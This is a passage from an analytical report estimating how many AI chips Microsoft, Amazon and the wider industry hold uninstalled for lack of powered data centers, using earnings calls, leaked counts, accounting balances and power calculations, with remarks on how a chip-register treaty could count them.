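Idle chips also tie up far more money than a finished building shell, so a developer can afford to wait for the utility more easily than a chip buyer can. Digital Realty spends about 20 to 25 percent of a data center's final construction cost on the bare shell. At its average American prices, the shell for a 48-megawatt data center would cost roughly $130 million to $160 million. Patel puts the power draw of a current rack at 120 to 140 kilowatts, so 48 megawatts could run about 27,000 GPUs in racks of 72. Even at the price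 of the older H100, those GPUs would cost more than $800 million.

It is harder to say how fast a stored chip loses value. Patel says that Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years while raising prices much less, which should make older chips cheap. Microsoft's Satya Nadella has said he did not want to buy too much of one generation. Yet Patel also reports AI companies renting H100s for as much as $2.40 an hour on contracts of two to three years, more than the chips rented for when they were newer. Old chips hold their value well while computing power is this scarce.

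A stored rack can also become unsuitable for the building meant for it. Patel expects Nvidia's upcoming Kyber racks to draw almost a megawatt each, around seven times as much as current ones. A hall designed for Kyber needs different wiring and cooling, so a buyer who redesigns a delayed site for the new racks may have to find another place for the old ones.

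## Microsoft: chips in inventory and too few powered buildings

Microsoft's Satya Nadella made the best-known admission that a company had chips it could not install in the autumn of 2025. News outlets repeated his statement widely, usually without including the question he was answering.

### What Nadella said

The day after Microsoft reported its quarterly results, Nadella and OpenAI's Sam Altman appeared on a Halloween episode of the technology and investing podcast BG2, *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*. The host, the investor Brad Gerstner, pointed out that Microsoft and Google had both said their cloud businesses would have grown faster with more GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive had told him that a glut of computing power was almost impossible in the next two to three years, and Gerstner assumed his guests agreed.

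Nadella answered that nobody could really predict the cycles of supply and demand. He said Microsoft's biggest problem at the time was getting power and finishing buildings near it fast enough, rather than a glut. A company that failed at this could have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in," he said, adding, "in fact, that is my problem today." He explained that Microsoft was short of warm shells (powered buildings ready for equipment), not chips.

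Nadella's remark about inventory is conditional, but press coverage often dropped the condition. TechRadar kept "may" in its headline, *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*, but stated in the article that Microsoft has such chips. Nadella nearly says so himself in his next sentence, although "that" could refer to either the stored chips or the shortage of buildings.

He gave no number, chip type, location or length of time. The remark is decent evidence that Microsoft had some stored chips in October 2025, but it doesn't show how many. It was also a convenient answer, because a shortage of buildings implies that customers are waiting, which is what an investor worried about a glut wants to hear.

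### What Microsoft told investors before and after

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had made the same point more carefully on the previous day's earnings call. She said that for the past few years the company had been short of "the space or the power" for its GPUs and CPUs (ordinary processors), not really of the chips themselves (Microsoft, 2025). She had expected supply to catch up with demand, but it had not, so she now expected shortages to last until at least the end of the fiscal year in June 2026.

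Microsoft may have caused part of the shortage itself. In February 2025, *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) reported findings by the investment bank TD Cowen that the company was dropping data center leases. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* adds that Microsoft was negotiating with nearly every supplier of space in mid-2024 and then stopped signing new leases. It abandoned well over 2 gigawatts of non-binding deals but kept binding leases on about 5 gigawatts due to start between 2025 and 2028. Because data centers take so long to build, many of the abandoned projects would not have been ready by October 2025 anyway, so the freeze probably did more to tighten supply in 2026 and later.

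Nadella also said on the October call that Microsoft does not pick one version of Nvidia's hardware and "load up for all the gigawatts we have," but buys some each year. A company that buys this way is unlikely to build up a large reserve on purpose.

Microsoft was nevertheless buying more hardware every few months. It reports on its earnings calls how much of its capital spending goes to short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs.

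| Quarter ending | Capital spending | Share on short-lived assets | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $34.9 billion | About half | $17 billion |
| December 2025 | $37.5 billion | About two thirds | $25 billion |
| March 2026 | $31.9 billion | About two thirds | $21 billion |
| June 2026 | $41 billion | About two thirds | $27 billion |
| September 2026 | $45.2 billion | About three quarters | $34 billion |

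Spending like this would have left more chips in storage if Microsoft had not also sped up installation. In April 2026, Nadella announced that the company had cut "dock-to-live" times for new GPUs, measured from arrival at the loading dock to first use, by nearly 20 percent in its biggest regions since the start of the year. By July, the reduction over the whole fiscal year had reached nearly 50 percent, according to the call transcript from Microsoft (2026).

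By Little's law, the stock of waiting hardware equals the delivery rate times the average wait. Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets rose by more than half between the September 2025 and June 2026 quarters, so halving the wait would have reduced the value of that stock by only about a fifth. This estimate assumes that GPUs kept a constant share of the spending and that the improvement in the biggest regions applied everywhere.

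Microsoft also gave the dock-to-live figures as percentages without the number of days, so outsiders cannot tell whether the wait fell from six months to three or from six weeks to three. The average probably covers only GPUs that have gone live. If so, a rack stuck in a warehouse would not count until it was switched on.

Hood said in July that Microsoft could "late bind" its more expensive components, or delay buying them until it was surer of demand. This should also keep its stock of uninstalled chips small, at least when buildings open on schedule.

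By October 2026, some of the delays came from Microsoft's suppliers. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Microsoft had spent $45.2 billion in the quarter after forecasting more than $50 billion. According to a Chinese report on the results, *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (凤凰网, 2026), Hood said Microsoft spent less because computing capacity from other companies would arrive later in the year than planned. She said customers still wanted more than Microsoft could supply.

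### Rationing with chips in storage

On the January 2026 call, Microsoft's Hood explained how the company allocates new GPUs when there are too few. Its own products, such as the Microsoft 365 and GitHub versions of its Copilot assistant, come first. Its research and product teams come next, and Azure, the cloud business that rents computing power to customers, gets the remainder. Azure had grown 39 percent in the latest quarter, and Hood said growth would have passed 40 percent if Azure had received every GPU that came online in the previous six months.

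The rationing continued into the summer. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Business Insider report in which Microsoft executives said the company was supplying Copilot before Azure's customers, even as it raised its cloud sales quotas by 30 percent. Small customers had the most trouble. *Microsoft Tightens Grip on GPUs, Pressuring AI Customers* (Holmes, Gardizy and Palazzolo) reports that well-funded startups competed for the remaining servers at higher prices after Microsoft and other clouds diverted GPUs to internal teams and bigger customers. The article uses "stockpiles" to mean chips available for use, not chips in warehouses.

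A company's stock of uninstalled chips and its unmet demand can grow at the same time. Suppose a company receives 100,000 chips a month, opens enough powered space for 80,000, and has new demand for 120,000. Each month, its stock grows by 20,000 chips and its unmet demand by 40,000. Buying more chips would only add to the stock, because the company has no powered space for them.

Free data center space does not always suit the hardware or the customer. A GB300 rack cannot simply go into an older hall built for air-cooled servers, and a customer whose data must stay in Germany cannot use a hall in Iowa.

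It can make sense for a company to rent chips from competitors while storing its own, because rented chips come with a building and a power supply. Microsoft lacked both, and SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* reports that the company contracted for billions of dollars' worth of capacity from CoreWeave and Oracle.

Microsoft's shortage also suggests that few of its installed chips were idle. Hood said in July that whenever engineers freed up capacity or brought new hardware online early, Microsoft sold the added Azure capacity within the same quarter.

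### The leaked count of 2.2 million chips

In August 2026 the Guardian, working with Ed Zitron, a writer and persistent critic of AI spending, published the first detailed figures on Microsoft's installed AI chips. According to ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026), a Russian summary of the investigation, internal documents showed about 2.2 million chips in operation. Microsoft had planned to have 1.8 million by the end of 2024. Company sources told the reporters that the total had hardly changed over the previous year.

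Outside experts had expected 4 million chips or more. They had no list of chips, so they estimated how much power Microsoft's AI data centers could use and divided it by the power each chip needs. One estimate was 6.4 million chips, based on 10 gigawatts, about 5 that Microsoft had in 2024 and 5 that it had added since. The other was about 4 million, based on 1.23 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2024 plus the same 5 gigawatts of additions.

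Microsoft rejected the Guardian's estimates, as eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026) also reports. A spokesperson said the estimates rested on wrong assumptions because the company uses many kinds of chips, including its own, and other equipment. According to ServerNews, Microsoft did not identify a specific error or provide its own figure.

*Where're All The AI Chips?* (Zitron, 2026) quotes a September Bloomberg article as putting Microsoft's total capacity at about 12 gigawatts, of which only about 2 centered on AI chips. Microsoft's Alistair Speirs told Bloomberg that newer AI tools also need more and more CPU servers, and that GPUs alone "don't make great AI infrastructure." Zitron then published his calculation that the chips in the leaked data accounted for 1.993 gigawatts, a figure based on their exact mix that he had held back in August.

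### Three explanations for the gap

The difference between 2.2 million chips and the 4 to 6.4 million that outsiders expected has at least three possible explanations, and different evidence would support each.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Microsoft bought the chips and stored them | Purchases far above the installed count, which jumps when new sites open |
| Microsoft never bought them, or they are counted elsewhere | Chips on the books of CoreWeave, Oracle and others, or in separate records for OpenAI |
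| The estimates were too high | Much less power going to AI chips than the experts assumed |

Bloomberg's figure matches the last row of the table. Both expert estimates work out to about 1.56 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the estimated number of chips depends heavily on the AI capacity assumed.

| AI capacity | Power per chip | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
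| 10 GW (higher estimate) | 1.56 kW | 6.4 million |
| 6.23 GW (lower estimate) | 1.56 kW | 4 million |
| 2 GW (Bloomberg) | 1.56 kW | 1.3 million |
| 1.993 GW (Zitron) | 0.91 kW | 2.2 million |

With Bloomberg's figure of 2 gigawatts, the experts' method gives 1.3 million chips, fewer than the 2.2 million in the leaked data, so no chips are missing. The 2 gigawatts may leave out cooling and other overheads, since it works out to 0.91 kilowatts per chip, not much more than the 0.7 that an H100 draws by itself. But even at the experts' 1.56 kilowatts per chip, 2.2 million chips would need only 3.4 gigawatts, far less than either estimate assumed.

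The mistake was probably to count all of Microsoft's new capacity as AI capacity. On its 2026 calls, the company spoke of adding a gigawatt of "capacity" in a quarter but did not say that all of it was for AI chips. In October 2025, it had promised to raise its AI capacity by more than 80 percent that fiscal year. An 80 percent increase on the 2024 figure of 1.23 gigawatts is 2.2 gigawatts, close to Bloomberg's figure, although AI capacity had presumably grown somewhat before the fiscal year began. The higher estimate was also implausible because 6.4 million chips would be nearly a third of all the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide.

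Zitron thinks Microsoft misled the public about this. The experts' mistake was understandable, since Microsoft also said that the great majority of its recent capital spending went to AI infrastructure.

In August, Zitron could not establish whether the leaked data included hardware reserved for OpenAI. The data probably covered the whole AI fleet, because his figure of 1.993 gigawatts is very close to Bloomberg's, unless Bloomberg's figure omits the same hardware. The data is more likely to omit rented chips. Hood's explanation for the low spending in October 2026 implies that Microsoft's capital spending includes some computing capacity supplied by other companies, and an internal list of Microsoft's own chips might leave that out.

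The best evidence that Microsoft has chips in storage concerns Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. Nvidia's public statements suggest that Microsoft should have had about a million Blackwell chips, but the internal documents showed fewer than half that number installed. If that indirect estimate is right, over 500,000 chips are unaccounted for, though some of them may be in data centers that Microsoft rents.

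Microsoft's spending is also consistent with a large stock of uninstalled chips. It spent roughly $91 billion on short-lived assets in the year to June 2026, while Zitron values all the GPUs in the leaked data at around $50 billion. CPUs, storage, networking and replacements for old servers account for some of the difference, but perhaps not all. If the number of installed chips stayed flat, much of the new hardware must have replaced old chips or gone somewhere the leaked documents did not cover. But a flat count is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's AI revenue, which more than doubled in the year to March.

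Some of the missing Blackwell chips could have been waiting for Fairwater, Microsoft's group of very large AI data centers. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* describes several sites, each with hundreds of thousands of GB200s and GB300s, and more than 2 gigawatts in total. Nadella said in April 2026 that the Wisconsin site had come online six weeks early. However, ServerNews cites satellite images showing only part of it working, and reports that Microsoft acknowledged in May that Fairwater was not yet running.

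Even if all 500,000 chips were in storage, that would not necessarily be an abnormal stock. They would fill about 7,000 racks and need up to a gigawatt of power. At the H100's price of about $31,000 each, they would cost $15.5 billion, a little over half of what Microsoft spent on short-lived assets in the June quarter. Blackwell chips cost more, and part of that spending went to other equipment, so the stock would equal perhaps two to four months of GPU deliveries. An ordinary three-month wait would produce about the same amount.

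Microsoft probably had stored chips, possibly hundreds of thousands, but no published document counts them. The evidence does not support Zitron's belief that most of Microsoft's GPUs are sitting in inventory, because Bloomberg's figure measures how much power goes to AI chips, not how many chips Microsoft has bought. The apparent gap between chips bought and chips powered comes mostly from estimates that were too high. Under a treaty register like the one Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors could count the chips recorded at Microsoft's warehouses.

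## Amazon: Nvidia racks received before sites could run them

Nadella gave no amounts for Microsoft, but Business Insider published dollar figures for Amazon on October 19, 2026, in an article based on internal emails and a recording of a staff meeting. The figures are forecasts of how much hardware would arrive each month, though many headlines presented them as the amount sitting in warehouses.

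### What Business Insider reported

In August 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was preparing for large deliveries of Nvidia's GB300 racks. Amazon normally paid for servers once they were in the data center, and its suppliers bore the cost until then, according to 智东西's *恭喜你把现金流搞成负的* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article. Under a new process called Early Rack Receipt, Amazon takes ownership of some racks before they reach the data center. Amazon adopted it because GPUs were scarce and the hardware might otherwise have gone to another buyer.

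In the emails, AWS forecast that it would receive about $5 billion worth of GB300 racks in August and about $3 billion worth a month after that "for the foreseeable future" (Sunil, 2026, *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses*). According to people familiar with the matter, some AWS sites had floor space for more racks but too little electricity to switch them on. The finished racks therefore went to intermediary warehouses. According to one email, an AWS team had no "clear forecasted path" for installing the racks it was about to receive.

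According to TechSpot, an Amazon spokesperson said the company keeps finished hardware near its sites so that it can install the racks as soon as power is available, and called this "best business practice." The spokesperson also denied that Amazon as a whole lacked a plan for installing the racks.

The denial does not contradict the email, which described one team's situation in August. The reply also confirms the main point, that some finished racks wait for power, but does not specify how many or for how long.

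AWS had been renting out GB300 servers since December 2025, according to its *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025). So by August it had halls that could run these racks, but not enough in the right places.

Amazon has a dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk" for electricity that it has arranged but might not get on time. It tracks bottlenecks in transmission lines, demands to cut consumption when the grid is strained, and contracts under which Amazon loses its allocation if a project misses a deadline. Amazon also found so few plumbers and electricians in West Texas that it had to pay for worker housing near its planned data centers.

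Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs AWS's infrastructure, told staff in September that the company's forecasts changed almost daily. In 2023 he promised Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that AWS would end its capacity shortage by 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *连亚马逊云都“缺电”* (2026). He now expects demand to still exceed supply in 2027.

Amazon's leaders say they prefer to buy servers late. On a podcast in October, Jassy said that Amazon has to pay for buildings two years ahead but for servers and network equipment only a few months ahead, according to 华尔街见闻's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元* (2026). He said Amazon would not buy the servers if demand disappointed.

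Receiving racks early weakens that protection, because Amazon now owns some racks before it has anywhere to run them. Its longer-term orders weaken the protection further. In August, Amazon agreed to buy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs through 2028 (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon to offload $8B worth of AI chips, lease them back*).

### How much could be in the warehouses

Amazon expected to receive $5 billion worth of servers in August, and some of those racks may have gone into a powered hall within days. Sunil's article reports that only some of the new racks are in warehouses, but its headline describes the full $5 billion worth as sitting idle there. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* (2026) similarly implies that Amazon cannot use any of the chips it is buying.

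The emails are the source for the value of the deliveries, but the account of sites without enough electricity comes from unnamed people. No one has published what share of the deliveries was meant for those sites.

ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, suggests that a rack of the previous model, the GB200 NVL72, costs about $3.7 million and a GB300 rack somewhat more. At $3.7 million per rack, the August forecast comes to about 1,350 racks, or 97,000 GPUs, and the later deliveries to about 810 racks, or 58,000 GPUs, a month. If a GB300 rack costs $4 million, these estimates are about 7 or 8 percent too high.

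The result fits Amazon's long-term order reasonably well. Two million GPUs spread evenly from August 2026 to the end of 2028 would be about 69,000 a month, though the order includes later generations of chips and may be in addition to earlier orders.

By Little's law, steady deliveries would produce the following stocks.

| Average wait | Value in storage at $3 billion a month | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
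| 1 month | $3 billion | 810 | 58,000 |
| 3 months | $9 billion | 2,430 | 175,000 |
| 6 months | $18 billion | 4,860 | 350,000 |

No source gives the actual wait, so nobody outside Amazon knows which row is closest. The average includes racks that go straight into a data center, so it could be a month or two even if racks for a few badly delayed sites waited half a year.

The dates rule out the largest figure, at least for 2026. On the emails' schedule, Amazon would have received $11 billion worth of racks under the new process by the end of October, counting $5 billion for August and $3 billion for each of the next two months. Even if it had installed none of them, the stock could not have been larger than that. A six-month wait would not produce an $18 billion stock until early 2027. (Racks that Amazon already had in storage before August would come on top.)

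The headline's $5 billion could still be about right by coincidence. At $3 billion of deliveries a month, it would mean an average wait of seven weeks. Kalyanaraman told staff that even an extra eight weeks' stock of equipment could tie up billions of dollars, which is consistent with the roughly $5.5 billion that eight weeks of deliveries would be worth. But he was explaining what such a stock would cost, and the accounts of the meeting do not show that Amazon had one.

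A stock of this size could be normal. CoreWeave once needed about three months to get from delivery to first revenue. At that pace, a buyer would have $9 billion worth of these racks waiting even if every site had full power. An outsider would need to know when individual racks arrived and started running to separate the effect of the power shortage from the ordinary wait.

In late October, Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 6,200 chips a day, or 185,000 a month. The 58,000 GPUs arriving each month under the emails' forecast would be less than a third of that monthly total. At the same pace, Amazon would take about four weeks to install the 175,000 GPUs in the table's middle row.

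The comparison is loose, because Jassy's figure presumably includes Amazon's own Trainium chips, which need different racks and may go to different sites. He also had an incentive to choose an impressive number. Still, a company installing chips at even roughly this rate is opening a lot of powered space, so the problem is probably concentrated at particular sites.

At the 120 to 140 kilowatts per rack that Patel gives for current hardware, the 810 racks delivered each month need roughly 100 megawatts before cooling, and a year's deliveries need 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts. According to Cleanview Research figures reported by 华尔街见闻, Amazon already operates 13.9 gigawatts of data centers in the United States and has another 44 gigawatts in development. It should eventually have room for the racks, but a few late substations could leave thousands of GPUs uninstalled in the meantime.

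### A larger stock without moving a rack

Early Rack Receipt changes when Amazon takes ownership of racks, which can add a large amount to its stock on paper. Suppose suppliers finish $3 billion worth of racks a month, and each rack spends two months in a warehouse near its site before entering the data center. At any moment, $6 billion worth of racks are in the warehouse. Amazon's stored stock is $6 billion if it takes ownership when racks reach the warehouse, but zero if the suppliers own them until they enter the data center.

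This may help explain why the August forecast was $2 billion higher than the later ones. Amazon may have begun by taking over racks that its suppliers already held, which would have happened only once. An uneven delivery schedule would explain the difference equally well, and the published accounts do not establish the cause.

It also makes Amazon's statement that it regularly keeps finished hardware near its sites harder to interpret. If Amazon used to take ownership only at the data center, some of the hardware waiting nearby must have belonged to someone else. A count of the chips Amazon owned would have left out that hardware in early 2026 but included it that autumn, showing a sharp rise even if no more racks were waiting.

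The process may also have increased the real stock of idle chips, because some of the racks might otherwise have gone to a buyer with spare power who would have switched them on. 华尔街见闻 speculates that Amazon's rivals would mostly have left them unused too. That seems too pessimistic about buyers as a group, since chips were scarce and high rental prices rewarded anyone who could run them. Outsiders cannot tell how many racks Amazon kept from buyers with spare power.

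If an agreement limited stored chips by owner, a company close to its limit could go back to the old contracts, under which its suppliers would own the racks in its warehouses. Those chips would not count toward any limit unless the suppliers had one too. If inspectors counted every finished chip in a warehouse, whoever owned it, the choice of contract would make no difference.

Amazon's sites had floor space for some of the waiting racks, so the company could also have used the loophole of mounting them in unpowered halls, where they would have counted as installed.

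Because Amazon takes ownership earlier, it pays sooner. At the September meeting, AWS's finance chief, John Felton, jokingly congratulated Kalyanaraman on turning the whole company's free cash flow negative. Free cash flow is the cash left from running the business after capital spending. Kalyanaraman did not dispute it and expected the figure to stay negative for about two more years. Amazon's free cash flow was minus $7.6 billion over the 12 months to June 2026, down from $18.2 billion a year earlier. By September, the 12-month figure was minus $42.4 billion.

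Receiving racks early can explain only a small part of the fall in Amazon's cash flow. The racks forecast for August and September were worth a combined $8 billion, about a tenth of the $75.9 billion in capital spending that 华尔街见闻's *现金流“烧穿了”* (2026) gives for the third quarter. Amazon would have had to pay for most of those racks within a few months anyway. The negative cash flow is therefore poor evidence of a large stock of racks in storage, though several reports presented the two together.

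### The plan to sell chips and lease them back

On October 1, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted to sell about $8 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the assets in one deal, and lease them back. Amazon had been gauging investors' interest for several weeks. The vehicle would borrow most of the money and raise at most 10 percent by selling shares. Amazon planned to offer all of the shares to outsiders so that accounting rules would let it take the chips off its balance sheet, according to RYT9's *Amazon เล็งขายชิป Nvidia* (2026), a Thai report.

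The number of GPUs that $8 billion buys depends on what the price includes. Deutscher cites an estimate of $60,000 to $70,000 for a Grace Blackwell unit, which combines two GPUs with one ordinary processor. At that price, $8 billion buys 114,000 to 133,000 units, or 229,000 to 267,000 GPUs. A complete rack holds 36 units, since Dell lists 72 GPUs and 36 processors for the GB300 model. At ServeTheHome's rack price, which also covers cabling, cooling and other parts, each unit costs about $103,000, and $8 billion buys only about 156,000 GPUs.

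华尔街见闻 points out that the value of the deal equals that of the racks forecast for August and September, $5 billion plus $3 billion, but this is probably a coincidence. The chips in the proposed deal are installed in more than a dozen data centers in five states, including Nevada and Virginia, according to KSL's *Amazon seeks to offload $8 billion of Nvidia chips to investors*, a Reuters story. (Deutscher has them in five data centers, possibly a confusion with the five states.) This suggests that Amazon was not selling racks from its warehouses. The reports also do not say that the chips are GB300s, and Grace Blackwell includes the older GB200.

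Even so, the plan raises the same problem for a count by owner. The sale would cut Amazon's total by at least 150,000 GPUs, although the chips would stay in the same halls and Amazon would keep using them. Amazon never owned some of the chips, since Reuters describes them as "bought or leased." So a single chip can belong to a finance company, sit in Amazon's data center and be used entirely for an AI developer's workloads.

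The structure doesn't require the chips to be installed first. A company with too many stored chips could sell them to such a vehicle while they were still crated, and agree to lease them back once it had power. If the vehicle were registered abroad, a count by the owner's nationality would assign the chips to that country. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is less vulnerable to this because its register would list chips by location and serial number, which a sale doesn't change.

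## How many chips are in storage across the industry

Nobody publishes a count of stored chips, either for the whole industry or for any large buyer. Hyperscalers do not disclose how many data centers they have built or their capacity, as Zitron complained in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, in May 2026. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal column by Asa Fitch, which found it curious that chipmakers were not warning about construction delays. Chipmakers may not know how much is being built. Epoch AI estimates how many chips the largest owners have, but it has no full breakdown of the rest, most of which are Nvidia chips.

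Outsiders can estimate the number of chips in storage in two indirect ways. One starts from the value of what companies have bought but not yet put into service, and the other from the electricity that all the chips sold so far would need. Neither method separates chips in warehouses from chips installed in data centers without power, so both may count the installed ones too.

### Construction in progress

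A company building a data center records the cost of each asset as construction in progress until the asset is ready for use. It then moves the cost to a permanent heading, such as buildings or servers, and starts to depreciate it. Construction in progress includes both crated GB300 racks and half-built substations, so the total doesn't show how much was spent on uninstalled chips.

Companies rarely disclose how much of their construction-in-progress balance is chips. Gaurav Kumar, an accounting professor at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock, called the account a "big hole" in which hyperscalers can bury many of their costs, according to GlobeSt (2025). Analysts therefore have to assume a split. DSHR's Blog (2026) describes how Morgan Stanley's accounting team divides hyperscalers' spending into AI and everything else, smooths out the construction-in-progress costs, and assumes that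 GPUs last up to six years and buildings 15.

The account totaled about $214.5 billion in 2025 across listed companies that were worth at least $20 billion and mentioned AI infrastructure in their filings, according to a count by the investment research firm Hudson Labs cited in iTiger's *For Investors, "Data Center Construction Costs" Are a "Financial Black Box"*. In autumn 2026, Chris Bryant's Bloomberg column gave a figure of nearly $350 billion for assets that AI companies owned but had not yet put into service, according to 卜, whose summary doesn't list the companies or give a method. The increase may partly reflect a different choice of companies.

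In September 2026, Zitron used a slightly higher total, $374 billion, and concluded that more than $200 billion worth of GPUs were in warehouses. If all of those GPUs are part of the $374 billion, they make up at least 53 percent of it.

Meta's accounts show how little the published figures reveal about that share. edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* gives the following balances, before depreciation.

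| Meta's property and equipment | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and network assets | $68.4 billion | $98.0 billion | +43% |
| Buildings | $47.1 billion | $55.6 billion | +18% |
| Construction in progress | $26.8 billion | $50.5 billion | +88% |
| All property and equipment | $164.7 billion | $233.7 billion | +42% |

Construction in progress grew about twice as fast as servers. Either a growing stock of uninstalled racks or a wave of new building projects could explain the difference. The separate line for servers presumably covers equipment already in service, so it doesn't help distinguish between the two.

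The balance rose by $23.7 billion over the year, an average of about $6 billion a quarter. Year-end figures don't show swings during the year, which could be large. If a company opened a big campus in November, billions of dollars would leave the account at once, even if its warehouses were as full as before.

The account sets an upper limit on the number of Meta's uninstalled GPUs. If Meta had spent the full $50.5 billion on racks at ServeTheHome's price of $3.7 million each, it would have had about 980,000 GPUs waiting at the end of 2025. The true number must have been far lower, because some of that money went to buildings.

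Leasing affects how much of a company's construction in progress is chips. Meta's March 2026 filing with the SEC (2026), the U.S. securities regulator, lists $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mainly for data centers and space in shared data centers. These leases are not on the balance sheet. If Meta bought racks for a leased building that was running late, the racks would appear in construction in progress but the building would not. The account could therefore be largely chips if a company leases most of its space, but would be mostly buildings and electrical equipment if it builds its own.

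### How much of the account could be chips

Applying Little's law to dollars instead of chips gives a rough estimate. Servers should pass through the account faster than buildings, so servers make up a smaller share of its balance than of spending.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to put about 60 percent of its 2026 capital spending into servers and 40 percent into data centers and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026). We assume that the whole industry splits its spending this way. If a building takes 18 months and the builder pays at a steady rate, the average dollar is spent nine months before the building opens. Buying land early or waiting for a grid connection would lengthen this, so the table also includes an 18-month gap.

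| Average wait for servers | Servers' share, if building money waits 9 months | Servers' share, if it waits 18 months | Value, out of $350 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14% | 8% | $27–50 billion |
| 3 months | 33% | 20% | $70–117 billion |
| 6 months | 50% | 33% | $117–175 billion |

Zitron's figures require GPUs to make up 53 percent of the account. For that to happen, the average server would have to wait about 7 months in the first case and 14 in the second, much longer than the few weeks to three months that seem normal.

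The calculation has flaws that partly offset each other. It assumes steady spending, but spending is growing quickly. Because servers are the most recent purchases, this growth raises their share by a few percentage points. Leased buildings are not in the account, which raises the servers' share further. But "servers" includes ordinary processors and storage, so the value of the AI chips alone is lower.

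The U.S. Census Bureau measures spending on data center construction separately from spending on servers. The annual pace of construction spending passed $75 billion in July 2026, according to Axios (2026), and *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* (Downing, 2026) later reported the record in its title. If that spending is also tied up for nine months on average, about $64 billion was in unfinished American buildings. The difference between that and the $350 billion includes land, sites abroad, and probably much of the power and cooling equipment, as well as chips. The Census figure also covers developers whose accounts may not be in the $350 billion.

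Server spending gives another check. Microsoft spent about $34 billion on short-lived assets in the September 2026 quarter. Alphabet's plan to spend $195 billion to $205 billion for the year implies about $30 billion a quarter for servers, at 60 percent of the total. If Amazon spent the same share of its $75.9 billion third-quarter total on servers, they cost about $46 billion. Together, the three companies were buying roughly $110 billion of servers a quarter. At that rate, a three-month wait would leave about $110 billion of hardware not yet running, and a one-month wait would leave about $37 billion.

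Zitron's $200 billion is high but not absurd as a dollar amount. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together spend about that much on servers in five and a half months. The industry as a whole would spend it sooner, because those three companies' figures omit Meta, Oracle, SpaceX and all the GPU clouds.

### The power balance

The other method ignores the accounts and compares electricity:

unpowered chips (in gigawatts) = chips sold × power per chip × overhead − AI data center capacity in operation

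Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each type the five largest makers, including Nvidia, Google and Huawei, have sold since the start of 2022. It multiplies each number by the chip's rated power, the most the chip can draw, and multiplies the total by 2.5 to cover the rest of the server, the network, cooling and losses in power distribution. All the chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. The chips alone would account for about 12 gigawatts of that.

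Epoch AI has only partial sales data from before spring 2023 and had to extrapolate part of the last quarter of 2025. These gaps matter less than uncertainty in the multiplier, which Epoch AI derived from a data center full of GB200 racks. Other facilities differ. The experts who estimated Microsoft's fleet for the Guardian assumed 1.56 kilowatts per chip, which is 2.2 times the 0.7 kilowatts of an H100. Lowering the multiplier by 0.1 reduces the total by 1.2 gigawatts.

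Some of the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 have also left service, and retirements may increase. The research firm BloombergNEF has suggested that companies short of space could remove older chips to make room for Nvidia's latest (Bryant, 2026, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*). Each removal would widen the apparent gap without adding any new chips to storage.

The capacity in operation is the least certain number in the calculation, because public trackers cover only some of it. The table therefore uses three round numbers for operating capacity at the end of 2025.

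| Assumption | Power needed | Gap if 15 GW is running | Gap if 20 GW is running | Gap if 25 GW is running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's overhead of 2.5 | 30 GW | 15 GW | 10 GW | 5 GW |
| Same, with 10% of chips retired | 27 GW | 12 GW | 7 GW | 2 GW |
| Overhead of 2.0 | 24 GW | 9 GW | 4 GW | −1 GW |
| Overhead of 2.0, with 10% retired | 22 GW | 7 GW | 2 GW | −3 GW |

Under different assumptions, none of them extreme, the estimate ranges from half of all chips sitting without power to more powered space than the chips need. Correcting for actual power use would shrink the gap further. Chips seldom all draw their rated maximum at once, so an operator can run more of them on a given supply than the ratings suggest.

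Even a real gap would not prove that anything was wrong. Chips sold in the most recent quarter made up 14 percent of all chips and 24 percent of computing power at the end of September 2025. Their share of electricity demand was probably between the two, since newer chips draw more electricity but also do more computing per watt. If every chip waited three months, chips accounting for about 4 to 7 of the 30 gigawatts would be waiting at any time. A gap of 10 gigawatts would mean an average wait of around five months.

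Mixing two measures of power can also distort the estimate. Some sources give the power available to the computing equipment, called IT load, while others give the power for the whole facility, including cooling. Zitron uses a ratio of 1.35 between them. At that ratio, 20 gigawatts of IT load is 27 gigawatts of facility power, so subtracting the wrong figure from Epoch AI's 30 gigawatts would cause an error of 7 gigawatts, as large as the whole normal stock.

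### What trackers of operating capacity miss

Zitron estimates that about 3 gigawatts of IT load came online in 2025, according to daily.dev's summary of his March 2026 article, *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*. At his ratio, that is about 4 gigawatts of facility power.

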